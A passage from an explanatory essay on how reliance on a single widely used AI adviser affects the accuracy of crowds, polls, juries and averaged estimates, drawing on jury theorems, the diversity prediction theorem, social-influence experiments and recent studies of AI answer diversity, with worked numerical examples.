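Each person's average discernment is the same in every row, so testing users one at a time would not distinguish the rows. If half of the AI's mistakes are convincing, ten acceptances only double the odds that its answer is right, and a thousand do no better. The acceptances can rule out unconvincing mistakes, because somebody would have rejected those, but they can't distinguish a convincing mistake from a right answer. In this example, any number of acceptances can multiply the odds by at most one divided by the share of mistakes that are convincing.

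To judge how much agreement proves, an onlooker therefore needs to know both the average rate at which people reject wrong AI advice, which experiments can measure, and whether different people reject the same wrong answers.

Groups sometimes filter out falsehoods well. Alexandra cites research which found that workplace rumours tended to be accurate and to become more accurate as they circulated, and suggests this is because the subject matters to the people spreading the rumour, several of them know something relevant, and they know which colleagues are unreliable. An AI's answer about a change in office rules might get this kind of scrutiny, but its answer about national crime figures probably would not, since few users have independent knowledge to check it against.

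### Reading friends and polls

Someone whose ten friends all agree usually doesn't know whether they asked the same AI. Goldman discusses a proposal by the philosopher John Pollock to assume that one expert's opinion has no bearing on another's unless there is evidence to the contrary. On that assumption, counting how many experts agree is reasonable. Goldman rejected the proposal because people in the same field are so often influenced, directly or indirectly, by the same third person. The same assumption is risky for friends too when more than a billion people use one AI.

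Unanimous agreement can be evidence that people did not judge independently. Suppose the man thinks there is only a 1% chance that his friends all took their answer from the same AI, and that otherwise they judged independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. Ten independent friends would all agree on only about 0.6% of questions, whereas friends repeating one AI would always agree. So when all ten agree, the chance that they used the same AI rises from 1% to about 62%, and the odds that they are right are about 14 to 1, instead of the 58 to 1 they would be if he were certain the friends had judged independently. If a thousand people agreed, he could be practically certain that they had not judged independently with a 60% chance each. Either something had influenced them all or the question was much easier than he thought. If they had all repeated the AI, the odds that they were right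 would be 9 to 1, the same as for the AI alone.

If someone has already asked the AI, friends who merely repeat its answer don't change the odds that the answer is right, though their agreement may feel like confirmation.

Friends who check the answer can add evidence, but only if he also hears from those who rejected it. With the 80% and 50% rates from before, and assuming the friends judge separately, each rejection multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If eight friends accept the answer and two reject it, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to about 62 to 1. If six accept it and four reject it, the odds fall to about 4 to 1, even though most of them agree with the AI, because a right answer would usually have convinced more of them. In practice, people who believed the AI may be more likely to mention its answer than people who doubted it. Someone with several hundred acquaintances could expect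 to hear from ten believers whether the answer was right or wrong, so hearing from ten would give him almost no evidence either way.

Copying changes what a poll's result means, even though a poll counts both sides. In the earlier crowd, 30% of people copy the AI and the rest are right 60% of the time. If the AI says yes, about 72% of the crowd will say yes when the AI is right, and about 58% will when it is wrong. In a large poll, a majority for yes is therefore no evidence that the AI is right, and a majority of only 58% is strong evidence that it is wrong.

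To read the poll this way, however, the pollster has to know how many people copied the AI. If 65% say yes, the AI could be right and copied by about 12% of people, or wrong and copied by about 42%. The pollster could get around this by asking respondents whether they had consulted an AI and separately reporting the answers of those who hadn't. If there were twenty such people, each judging independently and right 60% of the time, a split of 15 to 5 would give odds of 58 to 1 in favor of yes. Ten people who all said yes would give the same odds, because each no cancels out one yes. But some of the twenty may have got the AI's answer from a friend without knowing where it came from.

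## Jurors who all see the same evidence

People can't copy a verdict that an AI withholds, but everyone who asks it about burglaries still gets much the same evidence. When that evidence is misleading, most of them will make the same mistake.

Theorists of democracy have long disagreed about whether people who hear the same arguments still judge independently. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 1989 that voters compromise their independence when one backs an option just because another does, but not when one persuades another by argument. By that standard, an AI that offers arguments but no verdict leaves its users independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reply in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that an argument heard by many voters is a common cause, which can make their errors alike even if no voter defers to another.

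### One body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2004) give the simplest model of this in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. They imagine a jury whose members each inspect the crime scene from a different angle and find a separate piece of evidence. A larger jury of this kind has more evidence, and Condorcet's theorem may well apply to it. Members of a real jury, by contrast, hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, and in most legal systems they must ignore anything they learned elsewhere. Adding jurors to a real jury therefore adds new interpretations of the evidence but no new evidence.

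Suppose the wind has blown an innocent man's hair to the crime scene, and he has no alibi. Even someone who interpreted the evidence as well as possible would think him guilty. Dietrich and List call such an observer's vote the "ideal vote" and distinguish it from the "correct vote", which matches what really happened. Evidence is misleading when the two differ.

They assume that each juror is more likely than not to cast the ideal vote, whatever the evidence, and that the jurors' votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. The votes would not be independent if only the truth were fixed, because misleading evidence would lead jurors to make the same errors, as the newspaper did in the town.

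Dietrich and List prove from these assumptions that, as the jury grows, the probability that its majority casts the ideal vote approaches 1. The probability that the majority is correct approaches, but does not exceed, the probability that the evidence is not misleading. A larger jury therefore corrects for individual jurors' mistakes in reading the evidence, but not for faults in the evidence itself.

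To see how quickly a jury reaches this ceiling, suppose the evidence is fair in 90% of cases and each juror casts the ideal vote 70% of the time. If a majority casts the ideal vote with probability M, its accuracy is 0.9M + 0.1(1 − M), because it is correct when it reads fair evidence properly or misreads misleading evidence. A single juror is right 66% of the time. The table compares these juries with juries whose members are also right 66% of the time but make independent errors.

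| Jurors | Majority's accuracy with shared evidence | Majority's accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 11 | 84% | 87% |
| 101 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 90% | practically 100% |

Sharing the evidence lowers the accuracy of an eleven-member jury by only about three percentage points, because a jury that small would often be wrong even if its members' errors were independent. With 101 jurors, individual misreadings have averaged out, and adding members no longer makes the jury more accurate. A committee could therefore share all its evidence and lose little accuracy, but an electorate that did the same would lose ten percentage points.

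Dietrich and List also ask how sure a court can be of guilt once it has seen the vote. Suppose the court convicts only if the probability of guilt is above 95%. Suppose also that guilt and innocence seemed equally likely before the trial, and that the evidence misleads 10% of the time in either direction. However many jurors vote to convict, the odds of guilt stay below 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, so the court can never convict. Someone who counts the people repeating an AI's answer faces the same kind of limit, although the jurors are not repeating anyone.

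In the copying model, a very large crowd can outvote a wrong adviser if few enough people copy it, because everyone else has some access of their own to the facts. Jurors see only the shared evidence, so they can't outvote it when it is misleading, however skilled or independent-minded they are. A public that consults an AI falls somewhere in between, because some people rely on what the AI shows them and others know things from reading a newspaper, working in the police or being burgled.

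### Easy and difficult questions

Dietrich and List's assumption that people read every body of evidence better than chance is optimistic, because fair evidence can lead most people to the wrong answer. For example, if burglaries in a village rise from two to three, a report of a 50% increase is true. Most readers might conclude from it that the village has become dangerous, though a statistician would not.

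Dietrich and Spiekermann allow for both kinds of failure. In their example, a government asks a large group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and adopts the majority view. The government keeps the economists from communicating, but they still make similar errors because they use the same public data, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and the same theories, which underestimate how closely the prices of certain credit default swaps move together.

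Holding all these shared influences fixed makes the economists' remaining errors independent, but it also reveals the problems that most economists get wrong. The example of the town's newspaper showed the same tension between independence and competence.

Dietrich and Spiekermann keep the fixed circumstances and ask for less competence. Voters may be bad at some problems provided they are good at more of them, in a precise sense. A competence of 0.6 must be at least as common as a competence of 0.4, a competence of 0.9 at least as common as 0.1, and likewise for every such pair. Call a problem easy if each voter is more likely than not to get it right, difficult if each is more likely to get it wrong, and neutral if the chances are equal. Larger groups are then still more accurate than smaller ones, but the accuracy of a huge group approaches

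P(easy) + ½ P(neutral).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. The formula holds because Condorcet's reasoning applies to each problem separately, so the majority of a huge panel is right on every easy problem, wrong on every difficult one, and right half the time on neutral ones. If 80% of the economists' problems are easy and the rest are difficult, the majority is right 80% of the time.

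Another of their examples shows why the condition on competence matters. Half of all problems are easy, and each voter gets these right 99% of the time. On the other half, each voter is right 49% of the time, so the average voter is right 74% of the time overall. A calculation with these figures gives a majority of 1,001 voters an accuracy of about 63%, and a majority of 10,001 about 51%. The government would do better to ask one economist. The larger panel does worse because the example violates the condition, since voters have a competence of 0.49 on half the problems and never have a competence of 0.51.

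In a very large crowd, it matters only whether competence on a question is above or below one half. An AI that raised it from 0.6 to 0.9 would help many people but leave the majority's accuracy unchanged. Raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 would help hardly anyone individually, but would turn an almost certainly wrong majority into an almost certainly right one. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of Condorcet's theorem, a crowd's accuracy can't exceed the share of problems that its members find easy, so education and debate can still improve it. The original theorem makes both look unnecessary, because a big enough crowd is right anyway. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat a debate as one of the fixed circumstances, so it no longer threatens independence. It helps if it makes difficult problems easy and harms if it makes easy problems difficult. An AI's summary of the evidence can be judged the same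 way.

A crowd could get past the ceiling if every new member brought new and independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of chemists who each run their own experiment to find out whether a liquid contains some molecule. Even they would need to be sure that no shared factor, such as the liquid's acidity, was spoiling all the experiments. People who consult one AI about burglaries don't gather their own evidence, so a million of them may have little more evidence than one person.

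### The verdict or the evidence alone

Comparing the copying model with the jury model gives a rough idea of how much it might help if an AI withheld its verdict. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the results are calculated from them.

People who do not consult the AI are right 60% of the time on every question. The AI gives either a verdict or only evidence, and it fails on 10% of questions, meaning that the verdict is wrong or the evidence is misleading. People who get a verdict adopt it 80% of the time and otherwise judge alone, with the same 60% chance of being right. People who get only evidence are right 70% of the time when the evidence is fair and 35% of the time when it is misleading.

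When the AI's verdict is wrong, only people who ignore it and then judge correctly get the right answer, which is 20% × 60% = 12% of those who consult it. When the verdict is right, 92% of them are right. Averaged over all questions, they are right 84% of the time. People who see only the evidence are right 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 35% = 66.5% of the time, so the verdict is far better for anyone who simply wants the right answer.

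The majority is safe from the AI's failures as long as most people are still right when it fails. If p is the accuracy of people who don't consult it, and q the accuracy, when it fails, of those who do, this holds while the share of people consulting it is below

(p − ½) / (p − q).

For verdicts this is 0.1/0.48, or about 21%. Four in five of those people adopt the verdict, so the rate of following is 17%, which is the copying threshold for p = 0.6. For evidence alone it is 0.1/0.25, or 40%.

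| Share who consult the AI | Average person, verdicts | Majority, verdicts | Average person, evidence alone | Majority, evidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.4% | almost 100% | 60.7% | almost 100% |
| 30% | 67.2% | 90% | 62.0% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 72.0% | 90% | 63.3% | 90% |
| 100% | 84.0% | 90% | 66.5% | 90% |

Withholding the verdict helps the majority only when between 21% and 40% of people consult the AI. Below that range the majority can outvote its failures in either form, and above it the majority can't outvote them in either form. If everyone consults it, the majority is right 90% of the time with or without verdicts, although far more people are wrong without them. (A bigger crowd is not always better here, because the figures include a competence of 0.35 and never one of 0.65. With everyone relying on evidence alone, the majority is most accurate in a crowd of 63,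 though only by a few hundredths of a point.)

Dietrich and List's theorem explains how a crowd can give up so many individual right answers and gain nothing. If a very large crowd reads the same evidence, its majority will reach the ideal interpretation of it. If the AI also interprets that evidence well, the majority will reach the same verdict the AI withheld.

This suggests that whether people would do better with the AI's verdicts or with the evidence alone depends heavily on whether the AI or the public is worse at interpreting evidence. Suppose the AI has misleading evidence on 6% of questions and misinterprets fair evidence on another 4%. Its verdicts are wrong on 10% of questions, as before. A whole population that saw only the evidence would correct the misinterpretations and be right 94% of the time. But people also misread things that an AI reads correctly, as with the village's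 50% rise. If most people misunderstood fair evidence on a further 8% of questions, the majority would be right only 86% of the time, and the AI's verdicts, which are right 90% of the time, would be better.

The figures so far also overstate the unaided crowd's accuracy by making it right almost every time. Suppose that people judging alone are right only 45% of the time on 20% of questions, and that the AI fails on 10% of these harder questions and 10% of the rest. People adopt its verdicts as often as before. On both kinds of question, fair evidence raises accuracy by ten percentage points and misleading evidence lowers it by 25.

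| Share who consult the AI | Majority, verdicts | Majority, evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 15% | 98% | 80% |
| 30% | 90% | 80% |
| 45% | 90% | 72% |
| Everyone | 90% | 90% |

Now evidence alone does worse than a verdict at every level of AI use except the extremes. A correct verdict moves the people who see it so strongly that it needs to reach only about 11% of the population to make the majority right on a harder question. Fair evidence moves them by only ten points, so more than half the population has to see it before the majority changes. At 45%, enough people consult the AI that its misleading evidence makes the majority wrong on ordinary questions, but too few for its fair evidence to make the majority right on harder ones, so the crowd would do better without the AI.

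Withholding the verdict weakens the AI's influence, so the AI is less likely to mislead a crowd that would have been right and less likely to correct one that would have been wrong. How much the influence weakens depends on the assumed 70% and 35%, which experiments that show people only the evidence can replace with measurements. If a one-sided selection of evidence were as convincing as a verdict, only 12% of readers would get the right answer when it misled them, and the threshold would fall from 40% back to 21%.

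### How alike AI-supplied evidence is

All these calculations assume that when the AI gives misleading evidence, everyone who consults it gets that evidence. An AI could instead show different people different things. Suppose everyone consults it, and whenever it fails, half of them get misleading evidence and the other half get fair evidence. Then 52.5% of people are right, so the majority is right. If such partial failures happened on 20% of questions, each person would still get misleading evidence 10% of the time and be right 66.5% of the time. But the majority would almost always be right, instead of 90% of the time. With these figures, the majority is right as long as a failure reaches fewer than 57% of users.

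The variety of what an AI shows people could matter as much as its accuracy. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), a group led from the University of Copenhagen, tried to measure that variety in *What and Whose Knowledge?*. They tested 27 language models on 155 topics, of which 30 were general, such as nuclear weapons and free speech, and the rest were people and events from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay, and ran the models both from memory and with retrieval, in which a model receives passages from web pages before it answers. This produced 1.7 million responses.

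They then used another language model to split the responses into about 70 million claims, about 41 per response, and grouped claims that meant the same thing. Two claims went into the same group only if each implied the other. Simpler methods, which group sentences by how similar they look, would put the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory together with the claim that he is not.

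They score each model by its Hill–Shannon diversity, a measure ecologists use to count species. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. If a model makes four different claims equally often, the score is 4. If one of the four makes up 85% of its output and the others 5% each, the score is about 1.8, because a reader will mostly see one claim. A model with twice the score of another is effectively twice as diverse. Since larger samples turn up more rare claims, the researchers also trimmed the samples so that each covered about the same proportion of the claims its model would make.

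A revised version of the paper includes a comparison with the top 40 Google results for each topic, collected on 1 January 2026. Google's results had an average diversity score of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for OpenAI's GPT-5, the most diverse model.

Google's score is 18.7% higher than GPT-5's (3,110/2,621 ≈ 1.187), as Wright and colleagues report, so GPT-5's score is 15.7% lower than Google's. A University of Copenhagen press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), instead described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, and Digital Trends repeated the mistake. The difference between the two figures is small, but the "at least" is justified because the Google sample was less complete than the models' samples, so Google's true diversity is probably higher.

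GPT-5 is also not typical. Across all the models, the estimated score without retrieval was about 940. Retrieval raised it by about 657, or 70%, to roughly half of Google's. That is a large effect for a fairly simple change. It suggests that an AI searching the web exposes people to a wider range of claims than one answering from memory. The researchers warn that the benefit may disappear if the web fills up with AI-written text.

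Newer models were more diverse than older ones in every family except Alibaba's Qwen, with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 making the biggest gains between generations. This is evidence against the common worry that models are becoming more uniform. However, larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more and so repeat the same wording and facts. The newest model in the study dates from August 2025, so the study can't show whether the trend has continued since then.

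These scores are at best suggestive about a crowd's accuracy. A model's score covers everything it produces over 200 different prompts, but someone with a question about burglaries reads one reply. Two people who ask that question may well see the same three or four statistics, even if the AI could say thousands of different things about crime. Google's score has a similar weakness. It counts the claims on 40 pages, but a crowd benefits from that range only if its members read different pages. If nearly everyone clicks on the first result, search is a common cause too.

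Measuring the diversity of claims also doesn't measure the diversity of errors. Wright and colleagues didn't check whether the claims were true, and they say that diversity has to be weighed together with factual accuracy. A model that repeats the same correct burglary figures to everyone scores badly on diversity but misleads nobody. Another might offer hundreds of different arguments for the same wrong conclusion. The calculations above depend on how many users get misleading evidence at the same time, which can't be determined from a count of distinct claims.

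One of their results is more relevant because it concerns a slant that all users of a model might share. The researchers compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles on the same topics in English and in the local language. For five of the eight, the claims matched the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for none did they match the local articles significantly more. The prompts were in English, so the result doesn't show what people asking in the local language would get. It also doesn't show that the English articles are wrong. But where English and local accounts of an event disagree and the English one is mistaken, a crowd asking in English would get the mistake from the models more often than the correction.

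Retrieval may not fix this. It raised diversity most for topics where the search results were themselves diverse, and the United States benefited more than most other countries. All the models with retrieval used the same 20 search results for each topic. If competing AIs in everyday use rely on similar search results, people who consult different AIs may still get the same evidence.

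## Averaged guesses pulled towards one number

Many disputed facts are quantities, such as how many burglaries a country had last year. A crowd can answer such questions by averaging its members' guesses instead of voting. An AI's wrong verdict changes the result of a vote only if enough people copy it, but every guess that moves towards the AI's figure also moves the average.

### The diversity prediction theorem

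The accuracy of an average depends on how wrong the individual guesses are and how much they differ from one another. If errors are measured as squared distances from the truth, the relationship is exact:

crowd's error = average individual error − diversity of estimates

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus their diversity, which is the average squared distance between each guess and the crowd's average. The social scientist Scott Page called this the diversity prediction theorem in his 2007 book *The Difference*. Krogh and Vedelsby had published the same result in 1995 for groups of neural networks, where it is called the ambiguity decomposition.

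To prove it, write θ for the truth, xᵢ for one person's guess and x̄ for the crowd's average. Each person's error has two parts:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − θ)

The square of this is (xᵢ − x̄)² + (x̄ − θ)² + 2(xᵢ − x̄)(x̄ − θ). Averaged over the crowd, the first term is the diversity of estimates and the second is the crowd's squared error. The third averages to zero because deviations above and below the crowd's average cancel. So the average individual squared error equals the crowd's squared error plus the diversity.

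Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140. (The numbers here and in the worked examples below are invented.) Their average is 105, so the crowd's squared error is 25. The individual squared errors are 900, 100, 400 and 1,600, which average 750. The guesses' squared distances from 105 average 725, and 750 − 725 = 25, the crowd's squared error.

In his doctoral dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), Joshua Becker points out that the theorem does not require people to be independent. It is an identity, so it holds for any list of numbers, including guesses that everyone took from the same chatbot. A crowd's average is therefore never worse than its typical member, and a loss of diversity harms the crowd only if individual error falls by less than diversity does.

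Under the theorem, adding diversity does not by itself make a crowd more accurate. If two people who know nothing about the subject join the four and guess 0 and 210, diversity rises from 725 to about 4,160, but average individual error rises by the same amount and the crowd's average is still 105. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) therefore defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than mere spread among the estimates.

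### When an AI's number improves the average

Now suppose that all four people ask an AI and move halfway from their own guess to its answer.

| AI's answer | Guesses | Crowd's error | Average individual error | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70, 90, 120, 140 | 25 | 750 | 725 |
| 110 | 90, 100, 115, 125 | 56.25 | 237.5 | 181.25 |
| 95 | 82.5, 92.5, 107.5, 117.5 | 0 | 181.25 | 181.25 |

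Everyone ends up closer to the truth with either answer from the AI. Diversity falls by 543.75 in both cases, because people who halve their distance to a common number also halve their distances from one another. With an answer of 110, individual error falls by 512.5, less than diversity does, so the crowd's error more than doubles. With an answer of 95, individual error falls by 568.75 and the crowd's average becomes exactly right.

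More generally, if everyone moves the same fraction w of the way to the AI's answer, the average also moves that fraction of the way. It gets closer to the truth if the AI's answer is on the same side of the average as the truth is, and is not too far past it. The AI can miss on the far side by up to

(2/w − 1) × the crowd's own original error.

When w is one half and the crowd is off by 5, as here, any AI answer between 85 and 105 improves the average. An answer of 87 does so even though it is off by 13, but 106, which is off by only 6, makes the average worse. The AI has to be more accurate than the crowd only if people adopt its answer completely.

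The rule changes if some people move more than others. If the AI answers 110 and only the person who guessed 140 listens, his guess becomes 125 and the average falls to 101.25. The same answer made the average worse when everyone listened. An AI can therefore help a crowd even when its answer is on the wrong side of the average, if the people who are most wrong listen most.

Over many questions, the best fraction for each person can be very different from the best fraction for the crowd. Suppose the four-person crowd's figures are typical, with a crowd error of 25 and an average individual error of 750. Suppose also that the AI's squared error averages 100 and its mistakes are unrelated to the crowd's.

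| Fraction moved towards the AI (w) | Crowd's error | Average individual error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 750 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 484 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 213 |
| 0.88 | 78 | 88 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

The average is most accurate if people move their guesses a fifth of the way towards the AI's number, and it is less accurate than with no AI if they move more than two fifths. But each person's own guess is most accurate if they move 88% of the way, and if everyone does that, the crowd's error is three times what it would be with no AI. Cato and Inoue found the same conflict in voting, where people with good reason to trust a leader can make the majority less likely to be right by doing so.

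The AI helps less if it shares the crowd's misconceptions. If its errors are as large as the crowd's and uncorrelated with them, moving halfway to the AI's answer cuts the crowd's squared error by half. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8, the same move cuts it by only 10%.

### How many judgments a crowd is worth

The effective number of judgments expresses the cost of shared errors as a number of people. Suppose n people's errors all have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one person's error. For independent people it would be 1/n times. The correlated crowd is therefore as accurate as

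n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent people, and this number approaches a ceiling of 1/r as the crowd grows.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number, 100 people | Effective number, one million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) applied the formula, which they credit to the statistician Leslie Kish, to groups made up entirely of AIs. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 small and medium-sized models to 529 questions that can only be answered with an estimate. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, so thirty answers were worth about 1.1 independent ones. Errors were also correlated between different models, at about 0.6. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically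 reduced its error by 1.7%. If larger commercial models behave in the same way, someone who asks the same AI thirty times would learn little more than from a single reply.

Most people do not adopt an AI's number outright, but partial influence is enough to shrink a large crowd's effective number. If a million people start with independent, unbiased errors and all move halfway to the AI's answer, their own errors nearly cancel, and the average keeps half of the AI's error. When the AI is as accurate as one person, that average is about as accurate as the average of four people who never consulted it. When the AI's squared error is a tenth of one person's, it is about as accurate as the average of forty such people.

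A real crowd is less accurate to begin with than one with independent errors, because its members already share sources. If their errors have a correlation of 0.1 before anyone consults the AI, the average of a million guesses is only about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Suppose everyone then moves halfway towards the AI's answer, and the AI's squared error is a tenth of one person's and its error is unrelated to theirs. The average is then about as accurate as that of twenty independent guesses. As with votes, the AI helps most when the crowd wasn't very accurate without it.

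The formula applies to averages and can mislead when applied to majorities. In the earlier crowd where 30% of people copied the AI, the correlation of about 0.04 gives an effective number of about 26. The majority of 25 independent voters, each as accurate as the members of that crowd, would be right about 98% of the time, compared with 90% for the crowd's majority.

### Seeing other people's guesses

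The best-known experiment on lost diversity did not involve AI. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) recruited 144 students in Zurich and split them into groups of twelve, with each student alone in a cubicle. Each group answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the police registered in 2006. Students answered each question five times in a row and earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth. Between answers, they saw nothing on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's individual guesses on the remaining two.

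The students' guesses became much more alike when they could see each other's, but the crowd's error didn't fall significantly. On questions where they couldn't see others' guesses, neither the spread of guesses nor the crowd's error changed much. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that the students' individual guesses had improved. The theorem implies this, because if diversity falls while the crowd's error stays the same, average individual error falls by as much as diversity does. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted this and used the theorem to explain it. They objected that the group could mislead an outsider, because when the students saw other people's guesses, the true answer shifted from the middle of the range of guesses towards its edge, and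 the students became more confident without the crowd becoming more accurate.

Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140. If they each move 80% of the way to an AI's answer of 110, their new guesses are 102, 106, 112 and 116. Each guess is more accurate than before, but an official who consulted all four people would reasonably conclude that the truth is between 102 and 116. The range of the original guesses contained the truth, though individually they were much less accurate.

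Some students in this experiment guessed ten or a hundred times too high, so the ordinary average was a poor estimate. For the number of murders, it was 838, when the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured errors on a logarithmic scale, where the crowd's average becomes the geometric mean, which was 174 for murders. The theorem also holds on that scale.

On all six questions the ordinary average of the first guesses was too high and the geometric mean was too low. The crowd's error fell slightly when students saw the ordinary average. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that this average, though badly wrong, helped because it pulled the students' guesses up towards the truth.

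Whether such a number helps depends on how far people follow it. When people guessed the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, the geometric mean of their guesses was 338 km and the ordinary average was 1,959 km, while the true length was 734 km. If everyone had moved halfway from their own guess to the ordinary average on a logarithmic scale, the geometric mean would have risen to about 814 km, much closer to the truth. If they had done the same on the murder question, the geometric mean would have risen from 174 to about 382, much further from the truth.

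### One person at the centre

In the Zurich groups, everybody's guess had the same chance of influencing the others. A shared AI is more like a single participant whom everyone else can see. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, compared the two arrangements with 1,360 people recruited online. Participants estimated quantities in pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of people wearing hats. They guessed alone, then revised their guess twice, each time after seeing the average guess of the people they were connected to.

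Thirteen groups of 40 were in a network where everyone had the same number of connections. Another thirteen were in one where a randomly chosen person had many more connections than anyone else. Participants did not know which kind they were in. Eight control groups of 40 revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

In the equal networks, the average person's error fell by 23%. The standard deviation of the guesses fell by 43%, a loss of diversity like the one in Zurich, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%. The control groups' averages did not improve significantly, so practice alone does not explain the gain. Becker attributes the gain to the more accurate participants, who revised their guesses less than the others. This pattern held after he allowed for the fact that accurate people tended to start closer to their neighbours' average. The pattern resembles the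 example in which only the person who guessed 140 listened to the AI.

The networks with a central person lost about as much diversity, but on average their accuracy did not change reliably. The result depended on the central person's first guess. When it pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's average fell by 43%, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. The central person could help even with a guess less accurate than the group's average. If the truth was 100 and the average was 90, a central guess of 120 counted as a pull towards the truth, in line with the general condition for an AI's answer. In these networks, whether the accurate members held on to their own guesses no longer made a detectable difference.

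*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* suggests that such results also depend on how people's first guesses are spread. The Zurich questions show why they might. On all six, the ordinary average was too high and the median too low, so at least half of the students would have pulled the average down towards the truth if they had been at the centre. If a crowd's guesses were spread evenly around a slightly wrong average, only about half of its members would pull it the right way.

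Becker and his colleagues picked the central person at random, whereas people consult an AI because they think it knows more than they do. If it does, its answer will more often pull the crowd's average towards the truth, or be close enough to the truth to do little harm. But participants could not tell that so much of what they saw came from one person, and people who know they are reading an AI's answer might move further towards it. The experiment can therefore show how one dominant source affects a crowd, but not how much weight people give a chatbot.

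### Forecasters who could see the consensus

Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Estimize, a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast the earnings of listed companies. Forecasters there may know something that others do not, and seeing the consensus can lead them to rely less on that knowledge. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) asked when a large group like this gives accurate estimates.

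In an early draft, Da and Huang (2015) reported that users who viewed more public information before making a forecast gave less weight to what they knew privately. Their own forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate. If accuracy means squared error, the theorem implies that diversity fell by more than individual error did. The table of fractions above shows the same conflict between individual and consensus accuracy.

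Users who choose to look at more information may differ from those who don't, so the comparison alone could not show that looking caused the harm. Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize on experiments that restricted the information available for randomly selected stocks and users. *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020) reports that the independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and that Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts in November 2015. According to Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates, and hiding them made a "profound" difference.

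These results seem to contradict the online experiment, where seeing other people's guesses improved the average. One likely reason is that everyone there looked at the same picture, so there was little private information to lose. In another experiment, on financial forecasts, Becker found that social influence made individuals more accurate but did not appreciably change the average. Individual forecasts improved in all three studies, but the effect on the crowd's average differed.

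An AI's answer could do less harm than the Estimize consensus because it may contain knowledge that the forecasters lack, while the consensus contained only what they had already supplied. But if the AI draws mainly on published reports that the forecasters have read, its answer adds little, and people who move towards it still give less weight to what only they know.

### An AI trained on the people it advises

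So far, we have assumed that the AI's answer does not depend on the crowd. But developers train their models on what people write, and people increasingly write what an AI has told them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. In the model, each person starts with one private estimate of some quantity. The estimates are unbiased, independent and equally informative, and nobody receives new evidence afterwards.

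In each round of Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the AI's current answer and the beliefs of those they listen to. The AI then combines its previous answer with a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, where the weights represent how heavily each person features in the training data. Eventually everyone holds the same belief, so diversity is zero and each person is exactly as wrong as the crowd. The learning gap is the distance between this final belief and the simple average of the original estimates.

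Suppose 80% of people belong to a majority, who give 95% of their attention to one another, and 20% belong to a minority, who give 60% of theirs to one another. Without an AI, the minority's original estimates end up with 11% of the influence on the final belief, instead of the 20% that their numbers justify. Now suppose everyone gives half their weight to an AI whose training data represent both groups in proportion to their size. From the model's equations, the minority's influence rises to about 16% if the AI replaces 90% of its answer in each round, and to about 19% if it replaces only 5%. The slower AI preserves more of what people thought before it influenced them, because a faster one takes in beliefs that the network, and the AI itself, have already distorted.

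Slow updating helps only if the training data are representative. If the data give the minority a weight of 5%, the minority's influence falls to about 7% with the fast AI and 5% with the slow one, which is worse than having no AI.

A developer would not know exactly who listens to whom or how much people rely on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any range of training weights improves learning in all plausible cases. They prove that such a range exists if the AI updates slowly enough, but not if it updates too fast. They also find that local or specialised sources, such as community websites, improve learning in every case, even when they update quickly. Each source learns from people who know its subject, and an error on one topic doesn't spread to the others. Replacing these sources with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one topic.

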